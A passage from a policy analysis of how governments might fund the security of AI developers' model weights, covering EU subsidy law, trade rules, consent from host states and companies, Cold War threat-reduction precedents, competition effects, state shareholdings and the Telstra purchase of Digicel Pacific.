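| Subsidy that the law treats as harmless | Up to €200,000 per non-EU country over three years |
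| Subsidy unlikely to distort competition | Up to €4 million in total over three years |
| Merger that the companies must notify | EU turnover of at least €500 million for the target, a merging company or the joint venture, and more than €50 million in foreign contributions over three years |
| Bid for a public contract that the bidder must notify | Contract worth at least €250 million (with at least €125 million for the lots in question, if it is divided), and at least €4 million from one non-EU country over three years |
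| Investigation on the Commission's own initiative | No minimum |

The thresholds for mergers and public contracts count all contributions, including fair-price payments for goods and services. An American developer with large federal contracts could therefore pass the €50 million threshold without receiving any subsidy. But it would have to file a notification only if it took part in a large enough merger or bid. Security help alone never triggers a notification, although the Commission can open an investigation whenever it suspects a distortion.

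These figures may change soon. The Commission reviewed the regulation in July 2026 and plans to adopt changes in 2027, including a higher threshold for mergers, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The EU's First FSR Review* (2026). White & Case's *The FSR turns three* reports that a turnover threshold of €600 million would reduce the number of notified cases by 16 percent. The Commission has no plan to change the thresholds for public contracts, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

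Whether security funding distorts competition depends partly on whether it frees the company's own money for other uses. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of certain provisions of Regulation (EU) 2022/2560* (2026) explain that a subsidy for work outside the EU can still matter if the company could spend the freed money on its European business. They also count subsidies for research outside the EU as support for the European business if the company can use the results in services it sells there. An American grant for a secure enclave for model weights in Texas could raise the first concern, and a grant for new security software that also runs in the developer's European data centres could raise the second.

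The same guidelines suggest how a donor could design its help to avoid objections from the Commission. The Commission will look at whether the terms of the subsidy prevent the company from moving money into its European business. It gives little weight to a company's internal rules because the company can change them at any time. A maintenance-of-effort condition in the donor's contract would therefore be better evidence than a promise from the developer. The Commission also accepts subsidies that correct a market failure outside the EU, pay only for activities there, and draw private money into projects that would not otherwise happen. The part of SL5 that no developer would buy on its own might qualify. Subsidies with purely non-economic aims are also generally safe, but the guidelines give as examples the inclusion of minorities and people with disabilities, which is very different from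 protecting a company's main product.

If the Commission finds a distortion, some of the remedies it can order would make model weights less secure. It can require a company to license assets acquired or developed with the subsidy, or to publish research results. Licensing a model would give more people copies of the weights, and publishing the design of its defences would help thieves. The Commission must choose the least burdensome remedy that fully corrects the distortion, so repayment with interest is far more likely.

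Secrecy would make an investigation awkward for both sides. The Commission can inspect premises outside the EU only if the country concerned doesn't object, and the United States would presumably object to questions about the NSA's work. But if the company or its government doesn't cooperate, the Commission may decide on the facts it has. A case about occasional NSA warnings seems very unlikely. The Commission would have more reason to investigate a grant of several billion dollars towards an SL5 data centre, especially if the developer used the centre to train models for European customers.

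### World trade rules

The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on subsidies covers only goods. The WTO's services agreement commits members to negotiate about subsidies, but they have never agreed on detailed rules. A developer that sells answers from a model over the internet is supplying a service, so a country whose developers lose customers to a subsidised foreign rival would have a weak case at the WTO, even if it could prove the damage. The developers could not bring a case themselves, because only governments can.

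Hardware is different because chips and encryption devices are goods. If a government paid a manufacturer to develop the secure weight module and the manufacturer then exported it cheaply, other countries could challenge the subsidy or impose extra duties on the imports, provided they showed that it harmed their own industry. A donor that publishes the research results faces less risk of either response than one that funds a single exporter's production line.

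### Britain and the United States

Britain replaced the EU's system with its own Subsidy Control Act 2022. The definition of a subsidy is similar, but most payments need no advance approval. The public body giving the money judges whether the subsidy meets a list of principles, and a competitor can challenge the decision before the Competition Appeal Tribunal. Two of the principles are that a subsidy should change what the recipient does and that it should not normally pay for what the recipient would have funded anyway. Support of up to £315,000 per company over three financial years is largely exempt.

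The Act also exempts subsidies given to safeguard national security. This exemption is much wider than Article 346 because it doesn't depend on a list of weapons. A British minister who paid for a developer's SL5 building could rely on it if the purpose really was to keep the weights from hostile states. The government's *Secure AI infrastructure* programme also has a commercial aim, so officials who fund security under it would be wise to record which aim each payment serves.

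The United States has no general law against subsidising a company. Congress decides whether to fund a subsidy and on what conditions, and an agency may spend the money only for purposes Congress has approved. Competitors can protest when an agency awards a contract unfairly, but they can't challenge a subsidy as they could through a state aid complaint in the EU. The federal government could therefore pay for one developer's security and not others', and the main obstacles would be political. However, a developer that also does business in Europe would still be exposed to the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation.

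### Putting a price on free help

All the regimes that limit subsidies need some way to value help that arrives without an invoice.

| Regime | How the law values free services |
|---|---|
| EU state aid | The cost the company saves, compared with normal market conditions |
| Foreign Subsidies Regulation | Market benchmarks, adjusted or replaced if no direct comparison exists |
| WTO subsidy rules (goods) | Whether the company paid an adequate price, judged by market conditions in that country |
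| UK Subsidy Control Act | An equivalent sum in cash |
| United States | No general rule for subsidies |

These methods work for a test attack, because commercial testers publish or quote prices, and for a building, which has a market rent. They fail for a secret warning, because nobody sells one. Suppose that an agency spends $100 million a year watching a foreign spy service and sends its warnings to ten developers. The warnings to each developer could be valued at the cost of copying the text, which is almost nothing, or at an equal share of the agency's budget, which is $10 million a year. The benefit to the developer could be larger still. In the earlier example, warnings that halve the risk of theft save the developer $139 million a year in security spending. Depending on the method, the same warnings could be valued far below or far above the €4 million threshold in the Foreign Subsidies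 Regulation.

The draft block exemption avoids such disputes by covering only aid whose value officials can work out without a complex economic assessment. Nicolaides's list of such aid includes grants, loans and leases at a known market rate but not secret intelligence, so a member state that wants to give intelligence to developers has to rely on the public-task argument or notify the Commission.

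US agencies face the question of value when they decide whether to charge for their help. Under Circular A-25, a long-standing White House budget policy, federal agencies are supposed to recover the full cost of special benefits that go to identifiable recipients rather than the general public. An agency can argue that warnings to developers should be free because they protect everyone. But if it accepts that a permanent security team at one company's data centre mainly benefits that company, the policy favours charging the company.

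## Whose consent a donor needs to secure a foreign company

A government may be legally free to pay for a foreign developer's security but unable to do the work. It needs permission to enter the country, the building and the computer network, and a different party may control each. In Russia, the Americans could get most of these permissions from one government, although that government did not always control what it had promised.

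### What the agreement with Russia settled

Under the CTR programme, an umbrella agreement set the rules for all the help, and implementing agreements then described particular projects, the order of the work and the inspections. The umbrella agreement with Russia, the *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992), is only three printed pages long. Its clauses would be harder to apply to a private developer.

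| Subject | Terms with Russia | Difficulty with a private developer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Russia helps American officials and contractors enter and leave the country; implementing agreements cover inspections at the sites | The host government can issue visas, but the company decides who enters its network |
| Liability | Russia doesn't sue the Americans for damage to its property or injury to its staff, and takes responsibility for other people's claims | The host would take on the risks of a project at a private company |
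| Tax | Russia charges no taxes or customs duties on American work and equipment | The exemption is a further benefit to the company |
| Use | Russia needs written American consent to pass the help to anyone else, and may not use it for another purpose | The company may merge, change owners or move to another data centre |
| Audit | Americans may examine how Russia uses the help, and may inspect the records until three years after the agreement ends | The records show a foreign state how the company's defences work |

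The liability clause protected contractors as well as officials. If a hired crane injured a bystander, the Russian government would have to handle the claim. At an AI developer, a more likely accident is a test attack that takes the company's service offline for a day, and the customers who lose money might live in dozens of countries. The host government can't promise much about lawsuits in foreign courts, so contractors would also want protection from the developer. Liability was difficult enough between governments that a later multilateral agreement on nuclear projects in north-west Russia dealt with it in a separate protocol, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision*.

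### Facilities that Russia did not use

The umbrella agreement prohibited Russia from using American help for the wrong purpose, but the implementing agreements did not oblige it to use the help at all. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Construction Projects* described the consequences at four sites in December 2003. One was the plant for missile fuel that Russia instead used in space launches. Russian officials had mentioned plans for using the fuel this way as early as 1992, but the Pentagon never listed the risk in its project plans.

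Another project, a plant at Votkinsk for disposing of solid rocket motors, cost $99.7 million and never opened. Residents protested on environmental grounds, and in January 2003 Russia stopped the project because it could not obtain the land. American managers had expected the town to welcome the jobs because it was poor.

The largest sum went to Mayak, where the Pentagon was building a store for material from dismantled warheads. By July 2003 it had spent $372.8 million on the building and its containers. The store could hold 25,344 containers, but Russia planned to send only 6,250, partly because the United States had agreed in 1993 to buy uranium from Russian warheads, which removed much of the need for the store. The Pentagon had also signed its agreement with the Ministry of Atomic Energy, although the Defence Ministry held nearly 40 percent of the intended material. When the Americans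 asked for a written commitment in early 2003, atomic ministry officials said they couldn't commit to an amount without agreement from the rest of the government. They also saw no need for an amendment, since the building was already 90 percent complete.

At the fourth site, a chemical weapons destruction plant at Shchuch'ye, Russian authorities had approved only 13 of 38 design packages by June 2003, and the regional governor could still withdraw the land. This project survived, and by 2015 the Congressional Research Service listed it among the ways the Pentagon had helped Russia eliminate chemical weapons.

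The Department of Defense Inspector General concluded that more specific agreements, negotiated before the money was spent, would have reduced these risks. That seems right for Mayak, where the Americans lost bargaining power as construction progressed. It is less convincing for Votkinsk, because a stricter contract with Moscow would not have changed the residents' minds. The Pentagon's policy office also doubted that adding penalties for a government's failure to perform would be wise.

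Congress responded by requiring the Pentagon to obtain the permits needed to start construction before committing more than 40 percent of a project's cost, and to certify every year that Russia would use each facility as intended. The United States Code's *Cooperative Threat Reduction with States of Former Soviet Union* (2010) also requires on-site managers. GAO found in 2005 that the Pentagon was managing the programme better but could never fully remove the risk of depending on a host's cooperation. After more than ten years of talks, Americans still had no right to watch Russia load the storage facility at Mayak.

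The IAEA avoids part of this problem because its assistance begins with a request from a state, which at least shows that the government wants the help. A private power company that wants a security visit has to persuade its government to ask for one.

### Who has to agree when a company owns the weights

Suppose Germany wants to pay to better protect an American developer's weights, which are stored in a Norwegian data centre run by a British company. Germany might need consent from four parties.

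| Party | What it controls | Why it might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The American developer | The weights, the software and its own staff | Lost time, inspections and exposure of trade secrets |
| The US government | American clearances and export licences | A foreign agency would study the defences of a strategically important company |
| The Norwegian government | Entry to the country, permits and police powers | Foreign officials would work on its territory |
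| The British operator | The building, its power supply and its guards | Disruption to other customers in the same building |

The developer's investors may also have a say. Managers can usually accept a small grant on their own, but giving a donor a veto over moving the weights or selling the company affects the value of the shares. And, as at Votkinsk, a national government may not be able to secure a building permit.

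Some kinds of help require fewer parties to consent than others. Germany could send the developer a warning by secure email without approval from the Norwegians or the operator. An air-gapped enclave with armed guards would need the consent of all four parties. The easiest help for a donor to give is therefore help that doesn't change the building, the hardware or the staff.

### Foreign officials inside the company

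Under the 1992 agreement, American government employees in Russia had the same legal protection as an embassy's administrative and technical staff. A company can't grant that protection, so without an agreement with the host government, a foreign intelligence officer who works in a data centre could face prosecution for espionage, even if the developer had invited the officer. The host government might also suspect the officer of coming to copy the weights.

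Security clearances are a related problem, because the United States normally grants them only to its own citizens. A German specialist therefore can't simply join an American team that handles classified warnings. An American company under foreign ownership, control or influence can't hold a clearance of its own unless it limits that influence, for example by putting cleared American citizens in charge of the classified work. The form for declaring foreign interests covers contracts and debts as well as shareholders. A German security grant could therefore complicate the developer's access to American intelligence, which may be worth more to it than the grant.

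A donor that checks the work also learns where the defences are weak, which would help its own spies. The audit clause from 1992 would make this worse, because records stay sensitive for as long as the company uses the equipment. The donor could instead pay a private tester who reports the details only to the developer and tells the donor whether the defences passed. It would then have to trust a tester the developer might want to please.

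### Export licences and investment screening

Some protective equipment is under export control, including thermal cameras, which can spot an intruder in the dark but also have military uses. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department changed its rules so that certain American AI companies could receive such cameras for data centres in the United Arab Emirates under a licence exception, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). A donor may need a licence to install similar equipment elsewhere, and possibly another if the developer later moves it to a different country. Under American rules, even showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer can count as an export to the engineer's country.

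The weights nearly came under such controls too. In its last weeks, the Biden administration published a rule on the export of AI chips and model weights. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule (Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* gives the background). A control on weights might have required an American developer to get a licence before moving its weights to a safer building abroad.

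A donor that gives money without taking shares will usually avoid investment screening. The US government can review any foreign purchase that gives control of an American company, as well as smaller stakes in companies with critical technology if the investor gets a board seat or access to non-public technical information. A donor that took a stake and also inspected the developer's defences would be a likely candidate for review. A developer with business in the EU would also have to consider the Foreign Subsidies Regulation.

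### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The EU already runs a scheme in which public authorities request help for private companies. Under *Regulation (EU) 2025/38 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the EU Cybersecurity Reserve keeps private security firms ready to respond to serious cyber incidents. Its budget is €36 million, according to *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025), a leaflet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

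Only a country's cyber crisis authority or incident response team can apply for help on behalf of a company under attack. The request must describe the company, the likely damage and what the authority has already done to help. The authority must get an answer within 48 hours. It then signs an agreement with the security firm that settles liability, and the affected company may sign as well. The authority reports on the results within two months of the end of the work.

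The design avoids several of the obstacles above. The people who enter the company's network come from private firms, not from a foreign intelligence service, and they need a security clearance wherever a member state requires one. Firms under non-EU control can take part only if the Reserve might otherwise lack the necessary skills and the security risk is proportionate. Everyone involved may use and share information only as far as the task requires. ENISA needs the approval of the member states concerned to review an incident afterwards, and its review must leave out details of unpatched flaws that attackers are exploiting.

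The Reserve can also help countries outside the EU, but only those that have joined the Digital Europe Programme, an EU funding scheme, on terms that cover the Reserve. The European Commission first checks the country's preparations and its relations with the EU, and the Council of the EU must then authorise the help, for up to a year at a time. Moldova was the only such country to have benefited when the Commission proposed adding Ukraine, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*. Digital Watch's *EU extends Cybersecurity Reserve support to Ukraine* reports that the Council has since approved Ukraine. ENISA told Agence Europe that it could not disclose who had used the Reserve or for what, so outsiders can't judge how well the arrangement works.

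For model weights, the Reserve is a better precedent for obtaining consent than for preventing theft. At 1 billion bits per second, a thief can copy 2 terabytes of weights in less than four and a half hours, so responders who arrive two days later can find the intruder but can't recover the model. Authorities can convert unused response time into exercises or training, and a separate part of the regulation supports voluntary security tests, but neither pays for a shielded building. A one-year authorisation would also be too short for SL5, which Gekker and colleagues expect to take at least five years.

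A developer also might not qualify. The Reserve serves companies in sectors that EU law lists as critical. The list includes cloud and data-centre providers but doesn't mention AI developers as such. The Reserve might therefore help a data centre's operator but not the developer whose weights are stored there.

### Security terms for data centres in the UAE

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a 5-gigawatt complex of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi, beginning with 1 gigawatt. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* commits the project to "robust US security standards" but doesn't name any. It also promises a joint working group and a smoother process for UAE funds that invest in the United States, so the same deal covered both security and investment screening.

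The American commerce secretary said in a post, quoted by The National (2025), that such data centres could go ahead only with operators and cloud providers that the US government had approved. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, the UAE's ambassador in Washington promised regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments. *US UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*, from UAE Preferred, a site that promotes the UAE, credits the security framework to G42, an Emirati AI company. If so, a company that has to follow the rules also helped write them, and its promises are hard to assess without the framework's text.

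Under the July 2026 export rule, UAE government agencies can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence, but government-owned companies don't qualify automatically. Other companies need American approval, which depends partly on their record of following export rules. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists G42, its affiliate Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI among the companies that no longer need licences. According to the Federal Register, two UAE-based AI companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. Washington is therefore pressing these two companies to change nationality, as well as asking for the host government's consent.

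This method works because the companies want American chips. Washington can set terms without paying for security, and a company that rejects them loses access to the hardware. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes a similar arrangement, the Data Center Validated End-User programme, which approves operators in advance if they accept strict compliance measures. A donor that can offer only money would have much less influence over a rich developer.

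The published terms are mostly about keeping chips from reaching China. Guards and audits would also protect any weights on those chips, but the framework sets no security level for the weights. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States received in return for relaxing its controls. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (September 2026) reported that the war with Iran had led the UAE to reconsider how and where to build the complex. A list of approved operators does not protect the complex from such attacks.

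### When the host or the company refuses

A host government can block most help that involves people or equipment on its territory, even if the company wants it. It can deny visas, withhold permits or hold the equipment at customs. Under the EU scheme, it can decline to request help. Remote help is harder to stop, although a host could prohibit companies from sharing details of their defences with a foreign intelligence service. A host that hopes to steal the weights has the strongest reason to refuse, but it might also accept so that it could watch the new defences being built. Either way, the developer would probably be safer if it moved the weights to another country.

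The company can normally refuse help that its host government has accepted, because an umbrella agreement binds only the governments that signed it. To compel the company, the host would have to pass a law or make accepting the help a condition of a permit or public contract. Even then, the donor would depend on the company's engineers to explain the network and install the equipment, and reluctant engineers can greatly slow a project.

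A donor needs to settle the question of consent early. At Mayak, one Russian ministry could not commit material that another held, and a government that signs on behalf of a private developer has less control over the weights than Moscow had over its Defence Ministry. The three-way contract that the EU regulation permits is a better starting point, because the company can sign it. If everyone has read the same document, misunderstandings over who will be paid, like those in Belarus and Ukraine, are also less likely. The donor should have the necessary permissions before it spends most of the money, as at the Russian construction sites after 2003. Otherwise, a half-finished enclave gives it a strong reason to accept whatever terms the other parties propose.

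## Which companies gain from the assistance

A donor's choice of which developers to help changes the competition between them, because the companies left out must pay for the same protection themselves or go without. Within the donor's own country, the help tends to go to developers that are already ahead. Help given to foreign developers can strengthen a competitor of the donor's own industry.

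### Who qualifies

If a government can't help every developer, the obvious ways to choose among them are by what their models can do and how much computing power went into training them. By 2024, according to Belfield, a training run of 10^26 arithmetic operations had become the standard trigger for extra scrutiny. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, but officials can know it before training starts, while they often learn what a model can do only afterwards.

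Belfield expected rules for the most advanced AI to concern only five to ten of the largest companies, because no start-up, university group or open-source group could raise the money to train such a system. He counts this in favour of the threshold, since smaller developers avoid the burden of regulation. In a subsidy programme, the same threshold would put smaller developers at a disadvantage, because only their largest competitors would get help. A developer just below the threshold would also have a reason to train a larger model than it needed so that it could qualify.

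A capability test would include a start-up that built a dangerous model cheaply, but only once the model existed. The start-up would therefore have to train the model with whatever defences it could afford. An established developer whose last model had qualified it for assistance would already have a secure site when it trained the next one.

How much the chosen companies gain depends on the form of payment. In the invented example, the matching grant makes the developer much richer, but the smallest payment it would accept does not. A careful donor can therefore avoid giving companies most of the financial advantage. Classified warnings that rivals don't receive and a better chance to sell to the government are harder to offset.

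### Security ratings and government contracts

If governments promised to buy from developers that reach a verified security level, as Gekker and colleagues suggested, that level would work as a rating. Agencies with sensitive data might soon refuse to buy from anyone without it. A large developer can spread the cost of earning the rating over far more sales than a small one. At SL5, developers also need a state agency's help, because only a state agency can test defences against a state's unpublished attack tools. If the agency tests only the developers in its assistance programme, companies outside the programme can't earn the rating.

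Strict security rules don't always favour the biggest companies, though. Cosine, a London start-up, sells AI models for writing software that run on the customer's own computers without an internet connection. Its customers include defence contractors, and *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026) quotes its chief executive as saying that two better-known products are "legally off the table for a lot of our customers". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the advantage is plausible. A rule about where software runs helped a company that had raised only $8 million, whereas a security rating that required shielded buildings would exclude it. Such a rating would also be awkward to apply to Cosine, because its models run on its customers' premises, where the customers control much of the security.

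### Where the money ends up

Much of a security grant passes through the developer to the companies that sell it chips, data-centre space, shielding and testing. Private contractors received most of the money for American hospital security, which is acceptable if they deliver good equipment at a normal price. But when suppliers can't increase production quickly, the extra demand raises prices.

A standard formula in economics gives the share of a small subsidy that suppliers capture in a competitive market:

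suppliers' share = D / (D + S)

When the price rises by 1 percent, buyers cut their purchases by D percent and suppliers increase their output by S percent. For the invented developer, D is 1/ln(p0·L/k), or about 0.43. Suppliers capture 68 percent of the subsidy if they can hardly expand output (S = 0.2), but only 13 percent if they can expand it easily (S = 3). Secure chips take years to design, so the share is probably closer to 68 percent for the first few years.

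A grant to a leading developer can raise the price of security for developers outside the programme, including start-ups that receive nothing. Funding research on a chip that several manufacturers may then produce lowers prices in the long run, because it increases supply.

Developers that publish their weights gain little from the assistance, except perhaps a warning about spies before a release. Generous help for protecting private weights would also give these developers a reason to stop publishing. Officials who worry about misuse might welcome that, but start-ups and universities that build on free models would be worse off.

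### Mandates without money

If the government required every developer to build the same defences without paying any of them, small developers could be worse off than if it subsidised their rivals. The $921 million a year in the invented example is about 1.4 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, estimated as four times its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, but it would be 46 percent for a developer with annual revenue of $2 billion.

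Belfield argues that the companies concerned can easily afford to comply. That seems reasonable for tests and paperwork, which only the largest training runs would trigger. But a shielded building costs about the same whoever uses it, and a model that was cheap to train may need one. Small developers would be worst off if every developer had to meet the security requirements but only the leading ones received subsidies.

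Some security officials might not mind if small developers dropped out, because every additional company with dangerous weights is another target. This is a reasonable argument for letting fewer companies hold such models, but a poor reason to pay those that remain, since they already gain from having fewer competitors.

### When the state owns shares

A government that pays for a company's security may want a share of the company in return. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Cato Institute estimate that by June 2026 the US government had stakes or special rights in roughly 20 private companies. The best-known stake is in Intel. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) puts that investment at $8.9 billion, and the government acquired it by converting grants for chip factories into 9.9 percent of the shares. Axios' *Trump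 the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that the government often took such stakes in exchange for money originally meant to come without them. A developer that accepts a security grant should therefore consider that a later administration may ask for shares.

In mid-2026 OpenAI discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. The Financial Times first reported the talks, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* gives the details. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share to a public fund modeled on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, a 5 percent stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion. The talks were at an early stage, and none of the other developers had indicated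 that they would take part.

| Proposal | Government's share | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 percent of each leading US developer | Voluntary; would probably need an act of Congress |
| President Trump | No figure announced | Voluntary stakes; no details public by July 2026 |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders | 50 percent | One compulsory transfer of shares, with voting rights and board seats |

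The companies or their shareholders could challenge the Sanders bill on constitutional grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). All three proposals are meant to share wealth, not protect model weights, but they would make the government a shareholder in companies whose security it also funds and whose products it increasingly controls.

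The government already had considerable control over whether AI models could be released or used. Six days before the news of the talks, OpenAI had delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and for most of June export controls had kept two of Anthropic's models out of use worldwide. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* points out that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in whether it limits the company's releases. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would lose about $4.3 billion on paper.

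The equal stakes in all the leading developers that Altman proposed would reduce the government's temptation to favour one of them over another. If the government owned 5 percent of OpenAI and none of a rival, it would gain $50 million whenever $1 billion in value moved from the rival to OpenAI. If it owned 5 percent of both, it would gain nothing from the shift. But it would still profit when the leading developers as a group took business from companies outside the fund, such as future start-ups, so equal stakes would not protect newcomers from favouritism.

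A government that owns shares in an AI developer can have a conflict of interest even if none of its officials are corrupt. If a state agency has only one team that can carry out test attacks and two developers want it, the state has a reason to favor the one it owns shares in. The team might also find a serious weakness in that company shortly before the government plans to sell some of its shares. A strict regulator would tell the company's customers, but a shareholder would rather wait until after the sale. The conflict would add to the NSA's existing leverage over developers, but it could also weaken that leverage, because punishing a company the government partly owns costs taxpayers money.

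The best argument for the government taking shares in a developer it subsidizes is that they recover part of what the subsidy gives to investors. If the developer's $548 million gain from the matching grant all became profit, a 5 percent shareholder would be entitled to $27 million of it and a 50 percent shareholder to $274 million. Intel's shares rose by nearly 400 percent after the government bought a stake, although Axios reports that chip stocks in general did well. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits.

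Government ownership of shares does very little for security itself. In the invented example, a theft costs outsiders $36 billion. A 5 percent stake would add only $200 million to that loss, which hardly changes the government's reasons for preventing the theft.

Developers might have their own reasons to want the government as a shareholder. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to become profitable. An investor in both companies told Axios that the proposal looked like a political move to win favour with the administration. David Sacks, who had recently left his role as Trump's AI adviser, warned that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". These are guesses about motives and consequences that nobody has yet been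 able to test on an AI developer.

### Computing time and investment options in Britain

Britain has begun combining several of these roles on a smaller scale. In April 2026 it launched Sovereign AI, a £500 million programme that works like a venture capital fund. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* describes what start-ups can get.

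| Help | Terms |
|---|---|
| Investment | Typically £1–10 million for shares; the government doesn't publish the amounts |
| Computing time | Up to 1 million hours on the graphics processors (GPUs) of national supercomputers, free |
| Visas | Decisions within one working day for companies that receive investment |
| Research contracts | Up to £100 million in total for British start-ups and other small companies |

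The first six companies to receive computing time included Cosine, which got 500,000 GPU hours. In return, several of the six gave the state a right of first refusal, which is the chance to invest later, ahead of outsiders. The state therefore takes little risk at first and can buy shares in the companies that do well. By May the fund had also chosen three companies for direct investment, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). Google's parent, Alphabet, set up one of them, the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, so some of the benefit may go to American shareholders.

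The programme's aims are openly commercial. The finance minister, Rachel Reeves, spoke of supporting "strategic national champions". The fund's chair, James Wise, said that companies "must have the potential to be a huge commercial success", according to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026). Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists four criteria for computing time: strategic relevance, a path to growth, technical quality and a real need for the computers. Protecting weights is not one of them, which is understandable in an industrial programme. But if Britain paid for security through the same fund, the fund would probably turn down a company with a dangerous model and poor sales prospects.

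The state may already have a conflict of interest. The fund's first investment was in Callosum, whose software makes different kinds of chips work together. One of the first four research contracts on offer is for making public computers more efficient, including by mixing different kinds of chips. There is no evidence that officials designed the contract for Callosum, or even that Callosum has applied. But another bidder could reasonably ask whether the state would impartially judge a bid from a company it has invested in. The same question would arise if Callosum bid to supply secure hardware.

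State money can also help a company attract private investment. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of Chinese AI companies that had raised both government and private venture capital. In 71 percent of cases the government money came first, which may have signalled to private investors that the company was promising. A security grant from an intelligence agency could be an even stronger signal, because investors would assume that the agency had examined the company closely.

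### Paying for another country's developer

When a government pays for a foreign developer's security, it reduces theft by third parties, which helps everyone a thief might harm. The payment may also strengthen a commercial rival of the donor country's own companies, and it gives the developer's host government a better-protected strategic asset.

Suppose the developer in the invented example is abroad and accepts the smallest payment, $281 million a year. The expected harm to outsiders falls by $1.62 billion a year. If a tenth of that harm would have occurred in the donor's country, the donor pays $281 million to avoid $162 million in harm. It would need to bear about 17 percent of the harm to break even. Two countries that each bear a tenth could split the payment, each paying $141 million to avoid $162 million in harm. There is therefore a good case for joint funding even where no single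 donor would pay.

At this price, the donor's companies don't face a better-funded rival, as they would with the matching grant. But even the smallest payment might help the developer win customers, such as banks, that care about security. The payment could also hurt the donor's companies by leading thieves who fail abroad to target developers in the donor's country instead.

The effect on the host government is the hardest to estimate. Defences that stop other spies also stop the donor's, so the donor loses a possible way to examine the model. The host's armed forces can use the model with less fear that an enemy has a copy, and security against theft does not restrict how the owner uses it. Better fences at a Russian warhead store did not make the warheads more powerful, but a developer keeps improving its model and the host can use it every day.

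The strongest reason for a government to fund security at foreign developers is that a thief can use stolen weights against any country, whichever company trained them. Suppose that five developers have equally capable models, four of them in the donor's country, and that each faces an independent 5 percent risk of theft a year. The chance that at least one model is stolen in a year is then about 23 percent. If the donor secures only its own four developers and reduces the risk at each to 0.5 percent, the chance is still 6.9 percent, mostly because of the foreign developer. Securing the fifth developer to the same level reduces it to 2.5 percent. Paying for that security after the foreign developer's weights have been stolen would not undo the theft.

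The strongest reason not to pay is that the donor would certainly help a foreign company and a foreign state, in return for a reduction in risk that nobody can measure. A host government that is friendly now may be hostile in ten years, and the donor can't take the defences back. The host, unlike the donor, can also order the developer to protect its weights at its own expense, but it has less reason to do so if foreigners offer to pay.

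Public funding seems harder to justify for a rich developer in a rich country. The case is better where the developer is poor, the model is dangerous and the host country lacks the money or expertise to act. Australia and Ukraine's Western donors have each paid to secure networks in another country, with very different results for the companies there.

### Australia, Telstra and Digicel Pacific

Digicel Pacific is the largest mobile operator in the South Pacific, with about 2.5 million subscribers in Papua New Guinea, Fiji and four other countries. In 2020 Australian newspapers reported that China Mobile, a Chinese state company, might buy it. Digicel denied this, according to ITPro's *Telstra to acquire Digicel Pacific for $1.6 billion with help from government*, but the reports worried the Australian government. Whoever runs a mobile network may be able to intercept its traffic or shut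 it down.

The government initially approached Telstra, Australia's leading telecoms company, for technical advice. Telstra agreed to buy Digicel Pacific in October 2021 and completed the purchase in July 2022. Telstra (2021) describes the financing, and the Australian Government's *Telstra finalises acquisition of Digicel Pacific* (2022) confirms the public contribution.

| Part of the deal | Amount |
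|---|---|
| Price at purchase | US$1.6 billion |
| Telstra's own money | US$270 million |
| Australian government financing | US$1.33 billion |
| Possible extra payment to the seller, depending on results over three years | Up to US$250 million |

Telstra put up 17 percent of the initial price and received all the ordinary shares. Part of the government's money was non-recourse debt, so if the business fails, the government can't claim Telstra's other assets. Telstra also received insurance against political risks, according to Export Finance Australia's *Digicel Pacific*. Digicel led the market in every country except Fiji, where it came second, and had earned US$233 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation in the previous year. Telstra told its shareholders that the purchase exceeded all its criteria for acquisitions.

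The subsidy was much smaller than US$1.33 billion, because the government lent or invested that sum and expected a return. The Australian Government's *Telstra decision to acquire Digicel Pacific* (2021) describes the package as "designed to secure the Government a long-term return". The subsidy is the difference between those terms and what a private lender would have asked, and neither party published that difference. The money probably did affect whether the purchase went ahead, since Telstra had said it would buy the business only with government support.

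The official announcements mentioned secure and reliable infrastructure but not China. An Australian analyst called the deal a "political buy". If the purpose was to keep China Mobile out, Australia achieved it by changing who owned the network, and its own national champion became the dominant operator in several foreign markets. The announcements don't show whether the network became safer.

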